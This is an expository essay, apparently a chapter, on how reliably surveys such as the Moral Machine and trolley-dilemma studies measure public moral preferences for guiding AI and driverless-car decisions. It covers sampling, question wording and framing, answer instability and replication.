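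In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai found that 88% of the political science articles they reviewed gave every value of every feature the same chance of appearing. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. To test whether this choice affects results, they reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 respondents each chose between ten pairs of imaginary congressional candidates. When all values were equally likely, being a woman lowered a candidate's chances by 0.09 percentage points, practically nothing. But many of these candidates were unrealistic. A third of the Republicans, for example, wanted to raise taxes to reduce the deficit. When the researchers weighted the candidates to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

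The Moral Machine's numbers depend heavily on which comparison is used. In the random accidents, Awad and colleagues compared how often a character alone on one side was spared with how often a lone adult was. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than the adult's, far less than the 0.49 for age. A cat's chance was only 0.16 lower, which on its own could suggest that players barely distinguish between people and cats, yet the preference for humans over pets was the strongest in the study. The differences are probably small because the other side of a random accident can contain a crowd, and players often spare a crowd over a lone character, whoever that character is.

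The 0.49 also depends on a particular mix of accidents. The game showed accidents without crossing signals more often than accidents with them. Because those frequencies didn't reflect reality, the team gave equal weight in the analysis to accidents with no signal, legal crossing and illegal crossing. Equal weights don't reflect reality either, and nobody knows which weights would. The team says the frequency of such dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate.

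When there is no natural mix to copy, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend trying several mixes that make theoretical sense and checking whether the estimate changes. The Moral Machine data are public, so a developer could do this for age. If the preference for the young stayed strong whether jaywalking was rare or common, the developer could worry less about the mix. Otherwise, quoting 0.49 without the conditions would be misleading.

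### What sample size cannot repair

The standard error of the age result is 0.0008, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.488 to 0.492. This narrow interval reflects only chance variation among visitors like the ones who came, not the ways those visitors differ from everyone else.

The team relied on the game going viral, so the sample consists of people who came across it and decided to play. Among those who answered the demographic questions, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues tried to correct for this in the United States by *reweighting*, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. They sorted American players into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, and compared the size of each group with census data. Players fell into 280 of the groups, and the other 20 made up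 less than 4% of the census sample. Reweighting made little difference to the results, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

That is reassuring for those four characteristics, but reweighting assumes that the people who played resemble the people in the same group who didn't. Suppose women make up 30% of players, and the AMCE for sparing female characters is 0.20 among women who play and 0.10 among men who play. The overall figure is 0.13, and counting women as half the population raises it to 0.15. Suppose also that women who never visit the site have no such preference, while men who never visit it are just like the men who do. If players are a tiny part of the population, the true figure is about 0.05, so reweighting has moved the estimate further from it, and adding more players of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

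A worldwide figure also depends on how countries are weighted. The published figure gives more weight to countries with more visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Equal weighting would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let the largest countries dominate. Awad and colleagues think each option can be both justified and criticized.

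Their checks also rule out some simpler problems. The results were similar on phones and computers, whichever side of the screen an option appeared on, and whether an accident came early or late in the session. Players who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who saw only pictures. So misread pictures, like the medical symbol that confused Furey and Hill's relatives, probably weakened the measured preferences rather than creating them.

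Awad and colleagues defend their sample by suggesting that it resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first. They still warn policymakers not to treat the data as the "final word" on what society prefers. The resemblance is useful to a company that wants to know what its first customers will think, but much less useful to a government, because driverless cars will also endanger pedestrians who would never buy one.

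Other gaps come from the scenarios themselves. In the game, the car knows for certain who everyone is and who will die. "The Moral Machine Experiment" calls this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. A real car would have to work with probabilities, such as a 30% chance of killing someone who is probably a child if it stays on course and a 50% chance of killing an adult if it swerves. The 0.49 doesn't show how much extra risk people would let the adult face to protect the child. Someone who spares the child in every game scenario might still refuse to swerve here, and more answers to the original questions wouldn't reveal this, because players never faced uncertain choices like this one.

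A car also couldn't detect some of the features. A camera may be able to tell a child from an adult most of the time, but it can't see that a pedestrian is an executive. To act on the players' preference for executives over homeless people, a car would have to guess from something like clothing, and the players never said whether they would accept that.

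## Does the answer change with the wording, the options or the day?

Players of the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore who the people were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They replaced the game with one plain question per feature, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. In their main study, 87.7% of the 1,129 people given only those two options chose to save the women. Another 1,223 people could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% chose that option.

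The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks a car should ignore sex can still pick the woman when the only alternative is the man. But the forced version makes a slight preference look like a strong conviction, since even a slight preference decides the answer when the question mentions nothing except sex. Players of the Moral Machine had only a weak preference for women, probably because they could also consider who was crossing legally or who was inside the car.

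The participants were British and American adults, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. The match is less close than it would have been if Bigman and Gray hadn't excluded about a fifth of recruits, who failed attention checks. Still, no plausible sampling problem would explain a result of 97.9%.

A second study, with 843 Americans, tested whether people choose "treat equally" because it doesn't mention killing. Its third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law.

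In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car. But this was also a forced choice, so a person who wanted cars to consider age but not status had to accept both or neither. The result is therefore weak evidence about age alone.

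Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the game had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They think the same reasoning applies to sex, age and class.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that how a question is asked can affect the answer, but they think this is also true of Bigman and Gray's results. The first two options in the main study contain the word "kill", but the third doesn't. An equally accurate third option would be a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people," which sounds much worse. The second study used wording somewhere in between, which lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of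 the questions.

They also argue that the game allowed a kind of neutrality. A player who thought cars should ignore age could have decided every case on some other ground, such as keeping the car on course. If millions had done so, the measured preference for the young would have been close to zero. This is true, but players would have had to come up with that policy unprompted and stick to it. A player who used age only to break ties would look like someone who wanted cars to discriminate. Awad and colleagues concede that players had no way to state a preference for equality.

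Their best evidence comes from previously unpublished data from the website. After the 13 accidents, players who agreed to help explain their decisions were shown a page with nine sliders. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player could put it in the middle to value both equally. The team analyzed the sliders of 585,531 people. Four strong preferences from the game also appeared in the slider responses: saving humans, saving more lives, saving the young and saving people who cross legally. For four weak preferences, including the one for women, the most common position was the middle. Social status was the only clear conflict, because people had favored high-status characters in the game but put the slider in the middle.

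However, each slider started at an estimate of the player's own preference, based on the choices that player had just made, rather than in the middle. Someone who had saved the child twice would probably find the age slider already set toward the baby, and leaving it there counted as agreement. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only sliders that people had moved, and the pattern was the same. That helps, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of the starting position, because a person who drags a slider halfway back to the middle has moved it but left it on the side where it started.

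The sliders are therefore weak evidence for the preference for the young, but rather good evidence against the preference for high status. On status, people moved away from their earlier choices even though the starting position favored those choices. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices in the game reflected an implicit bias, and that players would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. A developer who trained a car on those choices would have built in a preference that the players rejected a few minutes later.

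### What "equally" tells a car to do

A car that treats a man and a woman equally must still hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people's preference is better described as *impartiality*, a concept they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons for choosing, such as sex. It doesn't determine whom the car should hit, so the car needs a further rule.

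The car could follow any of several rules, which are to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. But applying only one of these rules can give an absurd result. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A car that never swerves would kill both, and one that chooses at random among all three outcomes would sometimes kill both. A sensible rule would first exclude the outcome with two deaths and then choose at random between the other two.

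To find out which rules people like, the researchers recruited 102 people online and asked each of them nine questions about three pairs (a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, a child and an elderly person). Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different one of the three rules as the third option. The options stated the deaths explicitly. In the alternating version, for example, the car would alternate between "killing the doctor" and "killing the homeless person." This wording largely answers the complaint about the missing word.

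People chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time for gender and 73.5% for status, but only 41.2% for age. The other 58.8% wanted to save the child. Staying on course was the most popular rule, at 76.1%, ahead of random choice at 67.0% and alternation at 61.1%.

| Third option offered | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (2020, main study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
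| Decide without considering personal features (2020, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule: stay on course, choose at random or alternate (2025) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Yochanan Bigman worked on all three studies, so the drop doesn't come from rival teams each finding what they hoped to find. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because with 102 people the margin of error on the 41.2% is about ten points at most, and the nearest earlier figure is twenty points away. Paulo and colleagues suspect the wording, since people may find it easier to endorse equality in general than a particular rule under which a child will sometimes die. The samples also differed, so nobody can be sure how much of the drop the wording caused.

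A developer can be fairly confident that most people in these samples don't want cars to choose by sex, because a large majority said so under every wording. But most people rejected age as a criterion under two wordings and accepted it under the third, so it isn't safe to conclude either that the public wants cars to save the young or that it wants them to ignore age. A ministry defending Germany's ban on choosing by age should therefore not rely too heavily on the 77.3%. If a law would require a specific rule, such as staying on course, a survey about that law should describe the rule.

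### The order and wording of the cases

Changing the wording, unlike adding a third option, gives people nothing new to choose, so any change in the answers is harder to excuse. In the classic example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one in three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain program. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain program, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

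Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, found that philosophers were no less affected by the wording than other academics. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, using similar disasters. When the options described how many people would "die," 79% of the philosophers and 83% of the others chose the gamble. When the options described how many would "be saved," 32% of the philosophers and 43% of the others did.

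The order of the cases mattered too. Everyone rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one case, somebody flips a switch so that a runaway boxcar kills one person instead of five. People who saw this case first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side. People who had just read about someone pushing a man in front of the boxcar, or dropping him through a trapdoor, rated the switch case 4.2 on average, slightly on the bad side. Of the professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second.

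Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on these problems were no less affected. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

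This raises doubts about collective reflective equilibrium, which relies on people having had time to think and on experts reviewing their answers. Fifteen seconds is very little time to reflect, so a week of deliberation might still work. But the experiment does show that asking people to think carefully is no substitute for varying the order and wording.

Some apparent framing effects might be sensible responses to ambiguous language. The psychologist David Mandel points out that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," and "400 people will die" as "at least 400." On that reading, the certain program is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whether a case comes first or second, but people's answers to the second disaster shifted toward what the wording of the first had encouraged.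 Mandel's reading could still explain part of the effect. That would also be a problem for a developer, because the participants would have been answering a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask.

The disease problem is an extreme case. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral options either positively or negatively. In experiments that gave the two descriptions to different groups, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to favor striking results. If opinion would otherwise be evenly divided, an effect of 0.22 corresponds to roughly 55% support under one wording and 45% under the other, a small difference but enough to reverse a narrow majority. Knobe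 (2025) argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that framing research has also held up well when repeated.

Which of two acts people judge more moral can also depend on how they evaluate the acts and what kind of response they give. Landy, Lemli and colleagues report this in *Moral preference reversals*, based on six studies with 719 participants. A developer who combines ratings of single stories with choices between pairs may therefore train a model on conflicting labels, even if every participant answered carefully.

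### How many judgments survive reframing

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, thinks critics have made too much of these results, because framing can affect some answers without determining most of them. In one of her examples, an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants read about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. They judged the lie in three cases, with a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend as the buyer. Most participants thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger in either order, 88% when the stranger came first and 66% when the friend did.

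Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other and reads the difference as a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's answer, which leaves a 78% chance that the person would have answered the same either way. Across the studies she reviewed, about 80% of judgments would have been the same under either framing by this measure. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable, but his own examples of unreliable beliefs had error rates of around 45% or 50%, much higher than the roughly 20% she found.

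McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies. They add that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would switch, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. In the car story, 22 people in every hundred might go from "worse" to "not worse" and nobody the other way, but the percentages would be the same if 34 went one way and 12 the other. The share who would keep their answer is therefore somewhere between 54% and 78%, and her figure is the most favorable one the data allow.

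So her main point holds for the car story, where a majority would keep their answer on any assumption, but not for the disasters that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used. The gap between 79% and 32% means at least 47 of every 100 philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording. A developer could average the two figures and report that 55.5% favor the gamble, but no one has observed that result with a neutral wording.

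In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow raises the separate problem that framing might change how strongly people hold a judgment even when it doesn't change the judgment. A model that learns how much weight to give each consideration has to account for this, although a survey that only counts verdicts can ignore it.

To count the people who change their answer between two versions of a case, researchers have to show both versions to the same person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and argued that comparisons between groups cannot give an accurate estimate. However, people who notice that they have seen a case before may repeat their answer just to look consistent. Leaving a week between the versions reduces that risk, but some people will then change their answer because time has passed.

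### The same question on another day

In their kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients over ten sessions, mixing them in with dozens of other pairs. They switched which patient appeared on the left and reordered the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. Many participants dropped out early, so the results come from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

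When one patient was clearly the better choice, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they gave a different answer 10–18% of the time (10–15% in the paper's discussion section). In the second study, only 5 of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

Answers varied most when the person's own weights, estimated from all their other choices, gave the two patients similar scores. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the variation. On the pair that appears to be P5's, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. When the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

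The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only about six points more than models of two different people, which agreed on 73.4%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the modeling, because a model can't learn anyone's rule perfectly from 60 choices. To measure that part, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models of the same simulated participant agreed 88.6% of the time, nine points more than models of the same real person.

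In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) found something similar in sacrificial dilemmas, where killing one person would save several others. They asked 288 people to judge six of these dilemmas twice, about a week apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it." On average, 14% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other. The figure was 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs and 20% for someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The reversals were substantial, covering 3.6 points on average, and more than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

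The 14% in this study can't be compared directly with the similar figures from the kidney studies, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted how often a person's answers differed between two sessions, while Boerstler and colleagues counted how often an answer differed from the person's usual one. If everyone strays from their usual answer at the same rate, a rate of about 7.6% would make answers differ between two sessions 14% of the time. By this measure, people judging the dilemmas strayed about half as often as people judging controversial kidney pairs, although the dilemma figure leaves out people who moved to or from the exact middle of the scale.

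### What unstable answers do to a result

Suppose that each answer has a 14% chance of straying from the person's usual choice, which is about the rate for P5's pair. Two sessions agree if both answers are the usual one or if both stray:

0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76

A person asked the same question twice gives the same answer both times about 76% of the time. The figure is closer to 80% if some people often change their answers and others hardly ever do, as in the kidney studies.

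Now suppose that 60% of people usually choose Patient A and 40% usually choose Patient B. In a single session, A's share of the answers will be:

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.57

A true split of 60/40 appears as 57/43. Asking more people once each won't correct this, because the result will converge on 57/43. But a researcher who knows how often people stray can easily calculate the true split.

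In this example, where both groups stray from their usual choice equally often, the survey still works for a developer who only needs to know which patient is more popular. It can get the majority wrong if one group strays more than the other. If people who usually choose A stray 25% of the time, and people who usually choose B stray only 5% of the time, A's share is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.47, so B wins the survey even though 60% of people usually prefer A.

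Instability is a bigger problem when a model learns from individual answers. With the original 14%, about one in ten of the people who answered "A" usually prefer B, and about one in five of those who answered "B" usually prefer A. If a tool is meant to reflect one doctor's values, other people's answers can't cancel out these errors, so the doctor would need to answer again. If the errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three sessions reduces the error rate from 14% to about 5%, and five sessions reduce it to about 2%.

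Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out the close cases on which people waver, because those cases show how people make trade-offs. Choosing a patient who is better in every respect doesn't show how a person would trade years of life against dependents.

### Noise, indecision and changed minds

A person may answer the same vignette differently a week later for several reasons. The developer should go by their usual answer if they have a settled view and made a mistake, and by their latest answer if they have changed their mind. If they are undecided, they have no settled view for the researcher to find by asking again.

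The share of usual answers can't separate these cases. Imagine two people who each answer the same question in ten sessions:

- A A A A B B B B B B
- A B B A B A B B A B

Both people chose B six times, so both have a stability score of 0.6. The first seems to have changed their mind after the fourth session, while the second seems to be wavering. If four A's and six B's fell in random order, the A's would all come first or all come last only about once in 105 times. Researchers who publish only the average score leave out this information about order.

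Three sessions are enough for a rougher test on a whole group. If people have settled views and their first two answers differ only because of noise, those who switched are equally likely to have given their usual answer first or second. About half of them should therefore switch back in the third session. If they had really changed their minds, most would repeat their second answer.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third session. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again, whereas lasting changes of mind would have made another reversal less likely. Only 19% of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing a case. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse.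 This evidence isn't conclusive, since people often can't say why their judgments changed, but it suggests that most of the reversals were not reasoned.

That leaves noise and indecision, which are harder to tell apart. Long response times can suggest indecision, but people may also take a long time to reach a firm view. A more direct method is to let people say that they can't decide and ask how confident they are. Adding a small benefit to one option can also help separate two kinds of indecision. Someone who is indifferent between two patients should always choose patient A if A would gain an extra month of life. An extra month probably won't settle the choice for someone torn between years of life and duty to dependents.

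The distinction also affects how a developer should collect the data. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated respondents whose true preferences they knew to test *active learning*, in which software uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. One version learned faster than random questioning when the respondents wavered only on close calls. When the weights behind the answers kept varying, it did better only if the variation was small. When there were many features and respondents changed their preferences drastically partway through, it did no better than random questioning and sometimes worse, because it still relied on the old answers. Real people may waver in all these ways at once, so a developer would need repeated answers from a pilot group before choosing a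 method.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick A one day and B the next without being inconsistent. The choice still matters to the patients, and a model trained on a single session would treat whichever one the person happened to pick that day as a judgment about who should get the kidney. If the survey recorded "undecided" instead, the hospital could settle such cases by a published rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer.

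## Does the finding replicate, and for which people and scenarios?

Asking the same volunteers about the same two patients for two weeks shows how consistent their answers are. Researchers need new participants to learn what other people would answer, and new stories to learn what the volunteers would choose if the patients were different. Researchers have now run enough replications to show which kinds of vignette result tend to hold up.

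### The replication record

Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to study questions that other philosophers approach by consulting their own intuitions. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018) describes how 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 of these studies, published between 2003 and 2015 and chosen to represent the field. About 70% replicated. One looser test, based on the size of the effects, gives 28 out of 34, or 82%. The sample leans toward studies that are easy to repeat, because the project replaced some that needed too many resources.

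The success rate varied a lot with the type of study. Roughly 30 of the 40 studies varied the story itself, and these replicated very well. Studies that kept the story the same but changed the surroundings often failed to replicate, and so did three out of four studies that compared groups of people.

The philosopher Edouard Machery, who worked on the project, objected to drawing conclusions from so few group comparisons. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, he pointed out that one of the three studies that failed to replicate had originally found no difference between groups, while the replication did find one. He also argued that group differences tend to be small and that the replications had too few participants to detect them. One replication used 422 people, which gave it a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, about 0.4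 standard deviations. But published effects are usually too large, because small ones are less likely to reach statistical significance. If the true effect was 0.2, the chance of detecting it was only about 50%. Jonathan Phillips, another member of the project, first calculated 83% because he mistook the total of 422 for the size of each group, but he accepted the correction.

Machery is right about this, and the published paper contains a similar warning. A developer shouldn't cite the failed group comparisons as evidence that one population can represent another.

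One of the failures was Machery's own 2004 study of whether Westerners and East Asians differ in who they think a name refers to. Other teams have replicated it several times, and Justin Sytsma suggested in the same discussion that the original question was ambiguous, because participants could answer from a character's point of view or the narrator's. In the original study, 56.5% of Westerners gave one of the two answers, but only about 40% did in three American samples that Sytsma and a colleague tested. Later studies with a clearer question have replicated well. So a replication can fail because the question was bad, even when the effect is real.

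Psychology as a whole has a weaker record. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) retested 28 well-known findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and 15 replicated. The two trolley findings were among those that replicated. In the first, 71% of participants thought it permissible to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. The figures in the original study, by Marc Hauser and colleagues, were 89% and 11%. The effect was about half its original size by the project's standard measure, but still one of the largest in the project.

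### Trolley cases in 45 countries

In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that people object more to sacrificing someone when the killer uses *personal force*, such as a push. They also found that personal force matters more when the death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested both findings with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Each participant read a trolley story and a story with the same structure about a speedboat and drowning people, then rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The researchers grouped the countries into the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

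To measure the effect of personal force, the researchers compared two versions of the footbridge story, one where someone drops a man from the bridge with a switch and one where someone pushes him off with a pole. In the trolley story, the pole lowered the average rating by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. It also lowered the rating in the speedboat story, by 0.51 to 1.18 points. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Americans or to trolley stories.

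The second finding was clear only in the Western cluster, where personal force lowered trolley ratings by 1.23 points more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. The difference was 1.00 in the Southern cluster, where the evidence fell just short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. It was close to zero in the Eastern cluster, but there were too few data to tell whether the effect was present or absent. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 people per cluster, but after exclusions they had 690 Southern and 323 Eastern participants.

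Those exclusions removed 80.6% of the full sample. More than half of all participants were excluded because they were already familiar with dilemmas of this kind. Others failed attention checks, found the material confusing or were not native speakers of the survey's language. When Bago and colleagues put the familiar participants back in, the second finding became clear in the Southern cluster as well. When they excluded nobody, it also became clear in the Eastern cluster, though only for the trolley story. They hadn't planned the analysis without exclusions, so it deserves less weight, but it makes a real cultural difference look less likely.

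Strict exclusions make sense for testing whether a push affects moral judgment, because confused participants' answers provide little evidence about that, but they make less sense for learning what the public thinks. In the Eastern cluster, 19% of participants found the material confusing, compared with 9% in the Western cluster, and an AI system would affect those people too. Even before exclusions, the sample was mostly young, with an average age of 26.

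### A difference is easier to replicate than a level

In all of these trolley experiments, the result that replicated was a difference in how people judged two versions of a story. Developers usually need an absolute level, such as the share of people who would accept what the system does, and those levels have been much less consistent.

The largest collection of levels comes from the Moral Machine website's "Classic" mode, which had three traditional trolley cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed answers from 70,000 visitors. The table compares the average across the 42 countries with the results of the original study and *Many Labs 2*.

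| How one person dies to save five | Original study: permissible | *Many Labs 2*: permissible | Awad and colleagues: should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone diverts the trolley onto a side track | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| Someone diverts it onto a loop, where the person's body stops it | 56% | 53% | 72% |
| Someone pushes the person in front of it | 11% | 17% | 51% |

The order is the same in every column and in each of the 42 countries. A developer who wants a model to treat pushing as harder to justify than diverting can be confident that people agree. But results differ on whether most people would accept the push. A clear majority rejected it in two studies, and a narrow majority accepted it in the third.

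Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, because the website asked what the man "should" do and the other studies asked what was permissible. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults both questions about a story in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless it is diverted. Diverting the train toward a single miner was permissible according to 66.8% of them, and 71.4% said it should be done. Of the 333 people who called it impermissible, 89 still said it should be done. The 4.6-point difference is far too small to explain the gap between 17% and 51%, although the wording might matter more when the story involves a push.

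The website's visitors were also unusual. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues mention other research suggesting that acceptance of this kind of sacrifice has risen for decades, reaching about 45–60% among people born after 1990. If so, an accurate measurement of acceptance can become outdated. Youth can't be the whole explanation, though, since many of the participants in *Many Labs 2* were undergraduates.

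Differences in acceptance between actions are more reliable than levels of acceptance because many sources of error cancel out. Suppose that 50% of the public would accept one action and 30% would accept another, but survey respondents are 10 points more likely to accept either. The survey shows 60% and 40%. The difference is still 20 points, but an action that divides the public evenly appears to have majority support. Klein and colleagues concluded that their results depended more on the effect they were studying than on the sample or setting. That conclusion is about effect sizes, which in the trolley findings are differences, so it is not evidence that levels are equally stable.

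The Moral Machine's results have the same limitation. Bigman and Gray reproduced the game's pattern of preferences in their forced-choice condition, but that replication couldn't show how many people would want a car to act on those preferences.

Willingness to sacrifice one person also varies between countries. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so the usual comparisons overstate the gap between East and West. A company that tested a model's decisions only in the United States and China might conclude that it needed separate versions for East and West, even though Asian countries differ widely among themselves.

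Awad and colleagues suggest that some of this variation comes from *relational mobility*, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Other research has found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem for someone who can't easily replace lost friends. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated at 0.67 with willingness to divert the trolley onto the side track, although Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern. This is only a correlation between countries, so it can't show whether social pressure changes what people believe or only what they are willing to say. The difference matters to a developer because people who hide their views might be content with a system that acts on those views.

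### A few stories cannot stand for a whole class

Researchers often treat two or three stories as if they represented every case of a given kind, though most people accept that thirty participants can't represent a country. The psychologists Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny argued in 2012 that researchers should treat an experiment's materials as a sample, just as they treat its participants. Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument to other features of a study, such as its instructions and location, and complained that psychologists routinely claim far more than their statistics support.

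A developer who wants to know how much it matters to people whether a death is a means or a side effect would get different answers from different pairs of stories in the trolley replications. In *Many Labs 2*, the difference was 54 percentage points for one pair (71% against 17%) and 11 for another (64% against 53%). The first pair also adds a push, which probably accounts for much of its larger effect. But even stories with the same structure can give different results. In the Western cluster, Bago and colleagues found that the extra effect of personal force when the death was a means was 1.23 points in the trolley story and 0.64 in the speedboat story. They couldn't tell why, though the speedboat story always came second and had no drawing to help participants follow it.

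A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer wants to know the average level of support across a whole class of emergencies, and writes four scenarios at random from that class. Each of 1,000 people judges one of them. The uncertainty in the overall average, known as its standard error (SE), then has two parts:

SE² = S² / (number of scenarios) + P² / (number of answers)

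S is how much support varies from one scenario to another, and P is how much people's answers vary within a scenario. Let S be 15 percentage points, which is about the spread among the three cases in the last column of the table above. If average support is around 60%, P is about 47 points, because each answer is either a yes (100) or a no (0). Then:

SE² = 15² / 4 + 47² / 1,000 = 56.3 + 2.2 = 58.5

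The standard error is 7.6 points, so the margin of error is about ±15. A researcher who ignored the variation between scenarios would report a margin of ±3. Recruiting a million people would still leave the margin at almost ±15. Spreading the original 1,000 people over 40 scenarios would reduce it to about ±5.5, even though only 25 people would judge each one.

This is still too optimistic for most published vignettes, because researchers don't draw them at random. Philosophers devised the trolley cases to make intuitions conflict. Varying the details of one story doesn't solve the problem. The Moral Machine's millions of accidents, for example, all involve failed brakes and certain deaths. A developer would do better to list the situations the system is likely to face, write many different stories for each, and choose among them at random. For a kidney program, the stories might include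 a patient who missed appointments, one who has already had a transplant, and more pairs of patients with different numbers of dependents.

### Does a judgment about a person apply to a machine?

In many vignettes a human makes the decision, and a developer who uses the answers assumes that people would want a machine to decide the same way. Early evidence suggested that they might not. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the mine-train story in two experiments with a total of 316 people. Participants expected a robot to sacrifice one miner to save the others more strongly than they expected a human to do so.

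That difference has not held up well. According to Chen and Xie, Malle and colleagues reported in 2025 that, across thirteen studies, people held humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like this one. Chen and Xie's own experiment had a similar result. They told some participants that a repairman was at the switch and others that it was an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot," and 71.1% of each group thought it permissible to divert the train. When asked what the agent should do, 78.7% said the robot should divert the train and 73.1% said the repairman should. With about 250 people per group, that 5.6-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of up to about 13 points.

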